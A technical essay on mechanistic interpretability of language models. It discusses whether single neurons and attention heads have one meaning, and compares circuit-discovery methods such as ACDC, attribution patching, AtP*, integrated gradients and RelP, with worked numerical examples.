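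### Recursive generalization

Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization. Early in training, a neuron responds to a narrow pattern. It then extends to related patterns, and from those to others. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", later "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron after training might think it combined unrelated things.

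Features can share a neuron just because they rarely occur together (superposition) or because the network treated one as an extension of the other (recursive generalization). Cammarata notes that he helped propose both explanations and favoured superposition until recently.

If a neuron's meanings grew out of each other, checkpoints from earlier in training should show the neuron acquiring them in a sensible order, and later layers should treat them alike. If the meanings share a neuron because of superposition, the order should not matter much, the meanings should co-occur less often than expected by chance, and later layers should use other neurons to tell them apart.

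Cammarata attributes some puzzling neurons to generalization, but he also lists poor tools, poor explanations and poor learning by the network as causes, and he doesn't rule out superposition. In a frontier language model he found a neuron that mostly fired on "pr" but also on some Bengali and on web addresses in Base64, a code that turns data into strings of letters and digits. The mixture looked arbitrary until he decoded the addresses, translated the Bengali and found "pr" again. GPT-4's 2023 procedure would probably have failed on such a neuron. The example shows that an apparent mixture can have a simple explanation, but he chose it himself, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

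### From 1.7% to 70% and 90%

Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL with current AI tools and examined a random sample of 500 neurons. He estimates that about 70% have just one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times. Sampling error alone would make this figure uncertain by about four percentage points either way, and how strictly he judged each neuron could affect it far more.

He also estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% more have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Mowshowitz quotes him as finding similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, and little difference between dense models and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token.

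| Project | Model | Units examined | Rule for passing | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | All 307,200 neurons | GPT-4's description captures over half the variance | 1.7% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | GPT-2 XL | 500 random neurons | One main meaning | About 70% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles | One main job, offshoots allowed | About 90% |

All of the 2026 figures come from Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in interpretability. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the language-model audit preliminary, and he left the details of those experiments to a companion paper. The Qwen percentages depend on the audit's thresholds. According to Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o 'pensamento' da IA* (2026), the essay separates its observations from its proposed explanations and more speculative hopes. The essay had not been peer-reviewed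 when HeadTopics covered the dispute.

Mowshowitz considers the essay good work but objects that 1.7% and 90% are not directly comparable. GPT-2 XL has not changed since 2019, so the whole rise in its figure from 1.7% to 70% must come from the method. Part of the rise may come from better descriptions, since current models are much better at reading than GPT-4 was. Part may also come from an easier test, because a neuron can have one main meaning and still fire often enough on other things to fail the simulation score. To separate the two, a researcher could score the new descriptions of the 500 neurons in the old way.

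The 70% and 90% figures come from different models and count different units. GPT-2 XL's neurons are not gated and their activations hardly go below zero, so each has only one side worth describing. Qwen3-32B's neurons are gated and have two. If the positive side of a neuron detects legal language and the negative side detects recipes, an audit that scores each side, or pole, separately counts two successes, while most earlier work would have called the neuron polysemantic. If 90% of poles pass and the two sides of a neuron pass independently, both sides pass in 81% of neurons. Even those neurons may have two unrelated meanings, one on each side.

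Counting poles is still reasonable for circuit research, but it can't support a claim about how many whole neurons have a single meaning.

### Is "one main job" too loose?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and worked with Gurnee on sparse probing, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK reports that he thinks the essay's definition of a single meaning is too loose, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

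A loose definition of a single meaning could inflate the count of neurons that have only one. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026), an essay sympathetic to Cammarata, describes an imaginary neuron that fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, racing bicycle parts, warships, cigarette-wrapping machines and insulin. The items seem unrelated, but Italy produces all of them. Almost any eight things have something in common if one looks long enough, so the Italian explanation is worth accepting only if it predicts something new, for instance that the neuron also fires for Italian wine but not for Japanese sports cars.

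An audit can measure this risk by also giving auditors control samples that mix the top-activating text of two different neurons. The share of these samples that auditors credit with one main job shows how often they find a theme that isn't there. If that share were 30%, for example, an estimate that 90% of real neurons have one main job would need to be lowered substantially.

According to Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender cómo* (2026), Cammarata blames some of the earlier pessimism on imperfect visualisation tools, architectures that hampered learning in the deeper layers, and evaluations that could mistake a plausible explanation for a correct one. The concern about evaluations applies at least as much to an audit that looks for one main function per neuron.

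In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, he answers the charge of looseness by saying that researchers should treat a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings. He argues that the meanings are grouped because the network treats them as similar, so the grouping probably did the network no harm. In his view, a neuron often seems polysemantic because the observer has not yet found a good explanation. This reply is fair when the grouping is real, as it would be for a neuron that detects mass nouns. It is harder to accept as a general principle, because a researcher could then reinterpret any mixture as a similarity that people can't yet see.

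Nanda's other objection would apply even if the count were right. Hindustan Times reports his worry that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects might mean something quite different when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Cammarata answers that explanations constrain each other. As researchers describe more of the network, a wrong description of one neuron should conflict with the descriptions of the neurons it connects to. He therefore thinks that understanding the whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about most. His strongest hope is that this is most of what the field needs, but he calls that highly speculative.

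### What a circuit analyst needs from a neuron

A circuit analyst has to say what a neuron contributes to one behaviour, so describing it as having "one main job with offshoots" helps only if the main job is the one that matters for that behaviour. In a circuit for text about home repairs, for example, an analyst would probably label Cammarata's "iy" neuron "do it yourself", which would be accurate for those prompts. But if the neuron still fires on the bare letters "iy", that label would not explain a response to "Riyadh". The chain from "iy" to "do it yourself" makes historical sense, but the analyst needs a separate description for each end.

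A single label for the neuron's effect is enough only if later layers use the main job and the offshoots in the same way. Auditing only the text on which the neuron fires can't show whether they do. Cammarata comes close to this point in a quote in Hyperdimensional, where he compares neurons to control flow, the parts of a program that decide which instructions run next, and calls monosemanticity "almost the wrong question". He would rather ask what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out.

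Weak activations are a further problem because they can still matter to a circuit. Circuit searches select units by their estimated effect on the output, which is roughly the change in activation multiplied by the output's sensitivity to that activation. Suppose one neuron's activation changes by 0.5 and the logit difference moves by 2 per unit of activation, while another's changes by 8 and the logit difference moves by 0.05 per unit. Their effects are 1.0 and 0.4, so a search would rank the weakly active neuron first. If an audit treated activations of 0.5 as noise, the label it gave that neuron might have nothing to do with the neuron's role in the circuit.

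Even if few neurons lack one main job, their effect adds up in a circuit. If 90% of all neurons have one main job, and the search picks neurons without regard to how many jobs they have, about ten neurons in a 100-neuron circuit would lack one. A path through five of the circuit's neurons would consist entirely of neurons with one main job only 59% of the time. The 7% of neurons with two related jobs would often be easy enough to handle, since the analyst could check which job the task involves.

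Neurons with one clear meaning can also make circuits larger. Cammarata reports that bigger models learn narrower neurons, such as one that responds to a sense of righteousness when a bargain turns out to work better than an expensive alternative. A neuron like that is easy to label, but a model with very specific neurons may need many of them for a behaviour that a few broader ones could have produced.

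## Are whole attention heads cleaner units than neurons?

Many early circuit studies of language models avoided polysemantic neurons by building their graphs from attention heads and leaving neurons out. GPT-2 small, which many of these studies used, has 144 heads and 36,864 MLP neurons, so a researcher can ablate every head in turn and look at each result. Heads are also easier to inspect, because a researcher can display a head's attention weights over the text to see which tokens it gets information from. A neuron's activation is a single number, which doesn't show which earlier tokens it depends on.

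### The indirect object circuit

The standard example of a head-level circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). They studied how GPT-2 small finishes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a task they called indirect object identification (IOI). The right answer is "Mary", the name that is not the subject of the last clause. The model preferred the right name in 99.3% of their examples, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

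They worked backwards from the output using path patching. They ran the model on an IOI sentence but replaced one head's activation with its activation on a sentence with three unrelated names. They let this change reach only one chosen target, such as the final logits or a group of heads they had already identified. A large drop in the logit difference meant the target depended directly on that head.

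The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. At the second "John", some heads attend back to the first "John" or to the word after it, and write to the residual stream the information that the name is a repeat and where it first appeared. At the last word of the prompt, four "S-inhibition" heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John" and copy this information there. The copied information makes three "name mover" heads, which raise the logit of whichever name they attend to, attend less to "John" and more to "Mary".

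Wang and colleagues predicted from this account that if the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" to the middle of the prompt, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%.

Other parts of the circuit are harder to explain. Two heads work against the correct answer, and eight "backup" heads matter mainly when the name movers are missing. Ablating all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads compensated.

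The circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference when Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all the other heads. They also ran a strict completeness test, in which removing any group of heads from the circuit should have the same effect as removing it from the whole model. A search for the groups that did worst on this test found differences of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's logit difference. These groups mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not explain why they mattered.

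### What a head-level circuit leaves out

The 87% figure is not comparable to a score for a circuit of neurons, because all the MLPs kept running normally during the test. Ablating the first MLP block made the logit difference negative, meaning the model preferred the wrong name. Ablating any other block alone had little effect, but ablating the other 11 together lowered the logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1. The MLPs are therefore essential to the task, but the circuit doesn't explain what they do.

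Adding the MLP blocks as nodes would make the circuit more complete but not much more informative, since each block in GPT-2 small contains 3,072 neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for pairs of tasks and found that MLP blocks made up the vast majority of the components the circuits shared, while heads appeared mainly in the parts specific to one task. Listing the MLP blocks in a circuit therefore does little to distinguish one behaviour from another.

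*Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) studies attention heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "1" into "2". At the block level, the circuit between the input word and the output consists of only the first MLP and one head, but the MLP's output contains finer structure, including features for position modulo 10. The feature for 2, for example, is present in "2", "32", "February", "second" and "twelve", which helps explain how one head can count through both numbers and months. Some of this structure was visible in single MLP neurons. Among the 16 neurons that mattered most for counting, the most common pattern was to fire at every tenth number.

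A list of heads also leaves out what the heads pass to each other. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and its position, and that the position matters more. They did not know how the model represents this position, but expected it to be encoded mostly as the distance between the name's two mentions.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the model instead represents whether the repeated name first appeared before or after the word "and". To test this, they patched the outputs of two middle attention layers from runs on altered prompts into the original run. Changing the names, their absolute positions and the distance between the mentions preserved 93% of the logit difference, as long as the repeated name stayed on the same side of "and". Replacing only "and"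 with "alongside" preserved 43%. The original circuit contained the right heads, but identifying them had not been enough to discover the role of "and".

### Inspecting every head in GPT-2 small

Kissane and colleagues also used SAEs to estimate how many heads have more than one job. They trained one SAE per layer on the vectors that all 12 heads produce, placed side by side before the layer's output matrix mixes them. The direction of each learned feature therefore splits into 12 pieces, one per head. The length of each piece indicates how much that head contributes to the feature:

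share of head k in feature i = ‖d(i,k)‖ / Σ_j ‖d(i,j)‖

Here d(i,k) is the piece of feature i that belongs to head k, and the sum is over all heads in the layer. For each of the 144 heads, the researchers took the ten features with the largest shares and read sample texts that activate them. They counted a head as possibly monosemantic only if all ten features were closely related. Fourteen heads passed, so the researchers estimated that at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small are polysemantic.

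The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Ten features are a small sample of what a head does, so a head that passed may have other jobs. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that they may also have missed single-job heads because they didn't see what ten narrow features had in common. They could interpret about 80% of a random sample of features from this model. If each of a head's ten features had an independent 80% chance of being interpretable, all ten would be interpretable only 11% of the time. Counting uninterpretable features against a head would therefore fail most heads, even those with a single job.

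This measure and Cammarata's audit of neurons in GPT-2 XL don't show whether heads or neurons are cleaner, because their standards differ. Cammarata credited about 70% of the neurons with one main meaning, so heads look worse by comparison. But he allowed a neuron to have lesser meanings too, while a single unrelated feature was enough to fail a head.

Stronger evidence comes from ablating heads on different tasks. Two of the features Kissane and colleagues found for head 10.2 (layer 10, head 2) were for copying digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and for completing web addresses. They built test prompts for each task and ablated each head in layer 10 individually. Ablating head 10.2 had the largest effect on the loss for both tasks.

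Head 1.4 in a four-layer transformer without MLPs is a similar case. At some positions it attends mostly to the previous few tokens, and at others it acts as an induction head, finding an earlier copy of the current token and attending to the token after it. At the start of an indented line of code, it often attends to an earlier line with a deeper indent. Forcing the head to attend only to the start of the text cut the share of correct top predictions from 93% to 25% on induction prompts and from 100% to 4% on indentation prompts. Researchers built these artificial prompts to trigger each behaviour, so the results show that the head can matter for both tasks but not how often it does.

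### One operation on many topics, or several operations

A head that is useful for many tasks need not be polysemantic. Successor heads, for example, increment days, months, letters and numbers, which is one operation on several kinds of input. Gould and colleagues found such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

But they also examined the strongest successor head in Pythia-1.4B on ordinary text and found that it did more than increment. They measured how much the head reduced the model's prediction loss in 128 passages. Incrementing accounted for 38% of the reduction, and another 29% fitted none of their categories. The rest came from copying earlier tokens, predicting some later item in a sequence, and completing acronyms. Predicting a later item could be a loose form of incrementing, since the head's weights generally favour later items over earlier ones, but completing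 acronyms is harder to explain that way.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared the IOI circuit with a circuit for a task that looks quite different. A prompt might describe a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then ask for the pencil's colour. In GPT-2 medium, a larger model with 384 heads, they kept the top 2% of heads at each stage of path patching. The two circuits contained 32 heads between them and shared 25, or 78%. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about two. Merullo and colleagues caution that they have no exact way to measure overlap, and the figure depends on the cut-off they chose.

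Merullo and colleagues then tested whether the heads did the same job in both tasks. The model answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly, and the three IOI inhibition heads seemed to send a noisy, unhelpful signal. The researchers made these heads attend to the wrong colours, and did the same with one head that lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the name mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the IOI circuit. This is good evidence that the heads perform a general operation, something like choosing among candidates in the text. Because the researchers set the attention by hand, it doesn't show that GPT-2 medium uses the operation fully on its own.

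In a simpler example, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that its circuits for copying common and rare tokens shared a core of components. In Pythia-1b, that core included every head that met the definition of an induction head.

Circuit descriptions can handle a head that performs one general operation. An analyst can label it "copies the name it attends to" in the IOI circuit and "copies the colour it attends to" in the other circuit. The shared label, "copies what it attends to", lets the analyst predict what the head will do on new prompts.

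No single label fits a head that performs unrelated operations. Labelling head 10.2 as a digit copier would be accurate for digit prompts but wrong for web addresses, so an analyst would also need a rule for when each operation takes over. An arrow from an earlier component to this head would be ambiguous too, because it could belong to either operation. Circuits for copying digits and completing web addresses would probably both contain head 10.2, so counting shared heads would suggest a common mechanism where there may be none. Overlap between circuits is therefore weak evidence of reuse unless researchers also check what the shared heads do, as Merullo and colleagues did.

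### Telling the two kinds apart

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, a commercial Anthropic model, on a broad range of text. Earlier Anthropic studies had labelled two of these heads after a single task each, and both labels turned out too narrow.

One head measures line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. It also links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and joins the pieces of long words. The head's internal vectors fell into separate clusters for these three behaviours, and the researchers are fairly confident that the behaviours are unrelated. Unexpectedly, the year behaviour was strong only for years from 1000 to 1986.

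The other head selected answers to multiple-choice questions. None of the examples that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions, but in all of them the head seemed to find content that the model had marked as relevant and copy it. Its internal vectors formed one continuous cloud, and features that were almost perpendicular in the residual stream became similar after the head's own projection. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this head does one thing, but they are not fully convinced, partly because they can't yet describe the operation precisely enough to test it on new text. They offer these heads as case studies and do not revise the 90% estimate for GPT-2 small.

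They also point out that a neuron has only one output direction, while a head can write in many (up to 64 in GPT-2 small) and use different ones for different jobs. Later layers may therefore be able to separate a polysemantic head's jobs, even though a circuit that treats the head as one node combines them.

Splitting heads into smaller parts could help, but heads contain no neurons to serve as those parts. *Beyond Components* (2025) instead uses singular value decomposition to break each head's weight matrices into perpendicular directions. In head 9.6, one of the three name movers in the IOI circuit, it identified different directions for separating meanings, marking important entities and starting a sequence. If these descriptions are right, even a standard example of a name mover performs several smaller functions.

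Some computations may also be spread over several heads. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, a 2026 ICML paper, tested this by training transformers on artificial sequences with several independent hidden factors, so the researchers knew exactly what the network had to compute. Some heads specialised in one factor, some handled a factor jointly, and others contributed to several factors. A single head could look meaningless even when the group performed a precise computation. A search over heads might select every head in such a group without revealing what they compute together.

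There is weaker evidence of the same thing in a trained language model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) breaks a model's attention weights into learned components and finds that most of the components that determine where the model attends have some weight in every head of their layer. This makes computation across heads possible but doesn't prove it. Luger and colleagues suspect that language models spread single operations over several heads but know of no confirmed example.

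## How much larger is the search when every neuron is a node?

GPT-2 small has 256 neurons for every attention head, and Llama-3.1-8B, the model in which Arora and colleagues search for circuits, has 448. Using neurons instead of attention heads as nodes therefore multiplies the number of nodes by hundreds, and the number of possible edges by the square of that factor.

### Counting nodes and edges

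GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, or 36,864 in total. Neurons in the same layer compute in parallel from the same input and can't influence each other, so every edge must run from an earlier layer to a later one. The 12 layers form 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs, and each pair of layers has 3,072 × 3,072, or about 9.4 million, possible edges, for a total of about 620 million.

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each. The layers form 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 pairs, and each pair of layers has about 206 million pairs of neurons, which gives roughly 100 billion possible edges.

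| | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 144 | 1,024 |
| Pairs of heads in different layers | 9,504 | 507,904 |
| MLP neurons | 36,864 | 458,752 |
| Pairs of neurons in different layers | 6.2 × 10⁸ | 1.0 × 10¹¹ |
| Neuron nodes on a six-token prompt | 221,184 | 2,752,512 |

The last row counts each neuron once per token position. Edges that run straight along the residual stream join neurons at the same position, so six tokens give six times as many of these edges as one token. If edges may also pass through attention heads to later positions, there are 21 possible pairs of positions, and Llama has about 2.1 × 10¹² possible edges. On longer text, even the nodes become hard to list. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports 2.7 billion neuron nodes for Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model, on a 1,024-token prompt.

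### Testing one edge at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), an algorithm that tests every edge separately. ACDC starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each node, it takes the incoming edges one at a time, replaces the value each edge carries with the value from the counterfactual prompt, and runs the model again. If the replacement increases the distance between the model's predictions and the original ones by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the edge. Otherwise it keeps the edge.

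In one ACDC test case, GPT-2 small completes sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand. The nodes in that graph were heads and whole MLP blocks. Researchers can use neurons as nodes instead, but GPT-2 small would then have about 20,000 times as many edges to test. The compute ACDC needs grows with roughly the square of the number of nodes, because it makes one test per edge, although *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) describes the growth as exponential.

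Suppose a researcher has 300 pairs of agreement prompts, as Arora and colleagues did, and hardware that runs Llama-3.1-8B 100 times a second. Testing units one at a time takes one forward pass per unit and prompt pair:

| What the search tests | Forward passes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Every head | 307,200 | 51 minutes |
| Every neuron | 138 million | 16 days |
| Every neuron at each of six positions | 826 million | 96 days |
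| Every pair of neurons in different layers | 3.1 × 10¹³ | 9,700 years |

ACDC is slow, but when two neurons do the same job it can keep one of them, whereas a search that scores each neuron separately can miss both. Once ACDC deletes the edge from one neuron, the behaviour depends on the other, so ACDC keeps that neuron's edge. The order of the tests determines which neuron it keeps, and Conmy and colleagues found that the order in which ACDC visits edges affected their results in one case.

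### Scoring every neuron at once

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, replaces the separate tests with a single estimate for all units. Let a be a neuron's activation on the original prompt and a′ its activation on the counterfactual prompt. Write m(a) for the logit difference as a function of this one activation, with everything after the neuron recomputed. The exact effect of patching the neuron is

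effect = m(a) − m(a′)

Computing m(a′) takes a new forward pass for each neuron. Attribution patching avoids this by treating m as a straight line near a, which means keeping only the first two terms of its Taylor series:

m(a′) ≈ m(a) + (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

Substituting this into the effect gives the attribution score:

score = (a − a′) · ∂m/∂a

The derivative is the slope of the logit difference at the neuron's original activation. If a neuron's activation is 6.0 on "The parents" and 1.0 on "The parent", and the slope is 0.1, the score is 5.0 × 0.1 = 0.5.

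One forward pass on each of the two prompts in a pair gives a and a′ for every neuron. One backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients in training, gives every slope, because it moves from the output towards the input and reuses each layer's result for the layer before. Three passes per pair score all 458,752 neurons, so 300 pairs take 900 passes, which run in well under a minute on the hardware above instead of 16 days.

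Kramár and colleagues recommend the approximation for neurons and heads, which are numerous and have effects that are closer to linear, but are less sure that it works for whole layers. They also use the neuron's activation after the nonlinearity, as the equations above do, so that the method doesn't have to approximate the nonlinearity.

Even rough scores can rank edges usefully. Syed and colleagues extended attribution patching to edges and found that, in a small model that completes Python documentation, the scores accounted for only about a quarter of the variance in the effects measured by exact patching. Yet ranking edges by these scores matched circuits that people had worked out by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. Running ACDC on the edges kept by this ranking worked better still. Hand-made circuits are an imperfect standard, since their discoverers probably missed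 some edges and included others that don't matter.

Attribution patching also restricts the choice of measure. Conmy and colleagues recommended the KL divergence, which is at its minimum of zero when the predictions match the original model's. Its gradient at the unpatched model is therefore zero, and so is every attribution score. The logit difference avoids this problem.

### How a flat slope hides an important neuron

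Suppose the logit difference levels off as a neuron's activation rises:

m(a) = 4(1 − e^(−a))

The neuron's activation is 5 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual. Patching the neuron lowers the logit difference from 3.97 to 0, so the neuron is essential. But the slope of the logit difference at an activation of 5 is 4e^(−5), or 0.027, so the attribution score is 5 × 0.027 = 0.13. A neuron with a constant slope of 0.5 whose activation changes by 1 gets a score of 0.5 and ranks higher, although patching it has about an eighth of the effect.

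Attention weights level off in this way. A head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position so far, and converts the scores into weights that sum to 1. If one token already has nearly all the weight, a small change to its key makes almost no difference, but a large change can move the attention elsewhere. For example, with two tokens, if the difference between their scores falls from 5 to 0, the first token's weight falls from 0.99 to 0.5. The slope at 5 predicts a drop of only 0.03.

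Kramár and colleagues correct this in an improved method called AtP*. When the node is a query or a key, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use gradients only for the later steps. Doing this for every query and key takes less computation than two forward passes. The correction greatly reduced the number of important nodes that the method missed, but it doesn't change the scores of neurons.

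### When two effects cancel

The other correction in AtP* does apply to neurons. A neuron can affect the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what later layers do. Suppose the direct effect is +2.0 and the indirect effect is −1.8, for a total of 0.2. If the linear approximation makes the indirect effect 10% too large, it becomes −1.98 and the estimated total is 0.02, a tenth of the true value.

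To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues run one backward pass per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time so that one route drops out, and then average the absolute scores. They call this GradDrop. In a 12-layer model, suppose the whole indirect effect in the example passes through one later layer. Blocking that layer gives a score of 2.0, blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten leaves the score at 0.02. Their formula divides the sum by 11, which gives (2.0 + 10 × 0.02) / 11 = 0.2. This matches the true effect exactly only by coincidence, but the neuron's score is now ten times higher than the original 0.02.

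They tested GradDrop on neurons in Pythia-12B, an open 12-billion-parameter model, using a pair of prompts that ask which country a city is in, one for Barcelona and one for Beijing. GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the important neurons that had been ranked lowest. For two of the three neurons they highlight, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, as expected if direct and indirect effects cancel. The third had no direct effect, so if cancellation explains its low score, its indirect effects must cancel each other.

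### Checking for missed neurons

Researchers can easily catch neurons whose scores are too high by going down the ranked list and patching each one exactly, because the overrated neurons show little effect. A neuron whose score is too low never reaches the top of the list, so nobody tests it.

Kramár and colleagues therefore designed a check on the nodes below the cut-off. They choose a random subset of these nodes, including each with a probability of 1% or 3%, and patch the whole subset at once. After many such runs, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contained a given node with that of the subsets that didn't. A statistical test on the difference gives an upper limit, with, say, 99% confidence, on the effect that any missed node could have. Every run provides information about every remaining node, so this takes much less compute than patching them individually. The limit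 holds only if the effects of nodes roughly add up. Two neurons that each compensate when the other is patched would violate that assumption, but a random 1% subset would seldom contain both.

"AtP*: An efficient and scalable method for localizing LLM behaviour to components" measured how many forward passes each method needed to find and confirm the nodes with the largest effects in models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching beat patching nodes in random order, patching random subsets, and patching blocks of nodes and then searching within those with large effects. It was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated pieces of text. The neuron experiments included a set of 100 prompt pairs that call for "a" or "an". Averaging over many pairs reduced the benefit of GradDrop, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompts. The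 paper recommends the full AtP* for a single prompt pair, but plain attribution patching for neurons on a larger set of prompts.

Their results cover only ranking. They did not measure how close the scores came to the exact effects or count overrated nodes, since exact patching would remove those nodes.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, measures the slope at several points between a′ and a and averages the results:

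score = (a − a′) · (1/n) Σ [slope at a′ + (i/n)(a − a′)], for i = 1 to n

With n = 1 this is attribution patching. For the neuron whose effect levels off, more steps bring the score closer to the true effect of 3.97:

| Steps | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 3.06 |
| 100 | 3.87 |

Each step takes another backward pass, and Arora and colleagues used ten steps. Covering hundreds of thousands of neurons in ten passes requires moving many of them from a′ to a together. Each slope therefore also reflects changes in other neurons, which exact patching of a single neuron would not include.

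There are several versions for neurons. Marks and colleagues move the neurons' own activations in equal steps. Hanna and colleagues (2024) instead move the network's input and multiply each neuron's total change by its average slope. Arora and colleagues point out that this second version is wrong if the neuron changes unevenly. Suppose its activation rises by 4 in the first of two steps, when the slope is 1, and doesn't change in the second, when the slope is 0. The correct contribution is 4 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 4, but the second version gives 4 × 0.5 = 2. A third version, conductance, gives the correct result, but Arora and colleagues note that recent benchmarks don't use it.

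Other papers study corrections that take less compute. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a second-order term, which accounts for how the slope is changing. In the example, such a term computed at the original activation would raise the score from 0.13 to 0.47, still far below 3.97. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) tests whether the errors on a few exactly patched components can improve the estimates for the rest, after accounting for the compute those measurements take. It also warns that accurate scores for separate components don't guarantee a faithful circuit, since a circuit changes many components at once.

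### RelP's frozen nonlinearities

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the single backward pass but change the slopes that it computes. Arora and colleagues developed the same method at the same time and were the first to apply it to single neurons. The model runs forward as usual. On the way back, RelP treats part of each nonlinear step as a constant, fixed at its value on the current prompt:

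- Before each layer, the model divides the stream by a measure of its size. RelP treats the divisor as constant.
- In attention, RelP treats the weights as constant and counts only the information they carry.
- The usual activation function in gated MLPs is SiLU(x) = x · s(x), where s(x) lies between 0 and 1. RelP treats s(x) as constant.
- Where a gated MLP multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, RelP halves the gradient. This is the half rule.

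Treating s(x) as constant replaces the slope at the current point with the slope of a straight line from zero to that point. For the levelling-off function, this slope is 3.97 / 5 = 0.79, so the score for a drop from 5 to 0 is exactly the true effect of 3.97. The score is less accurate if the counterfactual activation isn't zero. For a drop from 5 to 1, the score would be 4 × 0.79 = 3.18, but the true effect would be 1.44.

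The half rule prevents double counting. With s held constant, a gated neuron's activation is a = s · g · u, where g and u are its two inputs. For s = 1, g = 3 and u = 2, the activation is 6. Multiplying each input by its slope gives 3 × 2 = 6 for g and 2 × 3 = 6 for u, a total of 12. Halving each gives 3 + 3 = 6, which is correct. Without the rule, the score would double at every gated MLP along a path, so a path through five of them would have a score 32 times too large.

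The contributions to each layer then add up to the output. This property, which Arora and colleagues call completeness, is unrelated to a circuit's completeness score and doesn't guarantee that a neuron's score equals the effect of ablating it. For example, a neuron may matter only because it changes where a later head attends. RelP holds the attention weights constant, so it gives such a neuron a score of zero.

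Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared scores from attribution patching and RelP with exact patching on 100 prompts from the indirect object task. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. They summed the scores over all the coordinates of an MLP output. The linear approximation is likely to be worst for whole MLP outputs, so the improvement for single neurons is probably much smaller.

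Arora and colleagues also ran RelP on a 2025 benchmark with heads and MLP blocks as nodes. They scored each method by the average distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1 over a range of circuit sizes, so lower is better. RelP and plain attribution patching on edges both averaged 0.08, two versions of integrated gradients averaged 0.10 and 0.16, and random selection averaged 0.74. On neurons, RelP found smaller circuits than integrated gradients. The agreement experiments don't include plain attribution patching, the simplest method, so they don't show how much RelP improves on it for neurons.

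### Picking a few hundred neurons out of 458,752

A circuit search then keeps the neurons with the highest scores. Even without approximation error, some would be selected by chance, because the scores come from a sample of only a few hundred prompts. A neuron that has no effect on agreement in general will still have a small average effect on any particular set of prompts.

Suppose these chance effects follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation s, and the search keeps every unit that scores above 3s. About 0.135% of irrelevant units will pass by chance, which is one or two of Llama's 1,024 heads but about 620 of its 458,752 neurons. If agreement depends on 200 neurons, each with a true effect of 3s, about half of them will pass, so the search would return about 100 relevant neurons and 620 irrelevant ones.

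The 100 relevant neurons that passed would also look more important than they are. Chance raised their scores above the cut-off, so they would average about 3.8s instead of 3s, and that average would fall back toward 3s on new prompts. Using four times as many prompts would halve the chance variation. At the same cut-off, almost no irrelevant neurons would then pass, but the search would still miss about half of the relevant ones.

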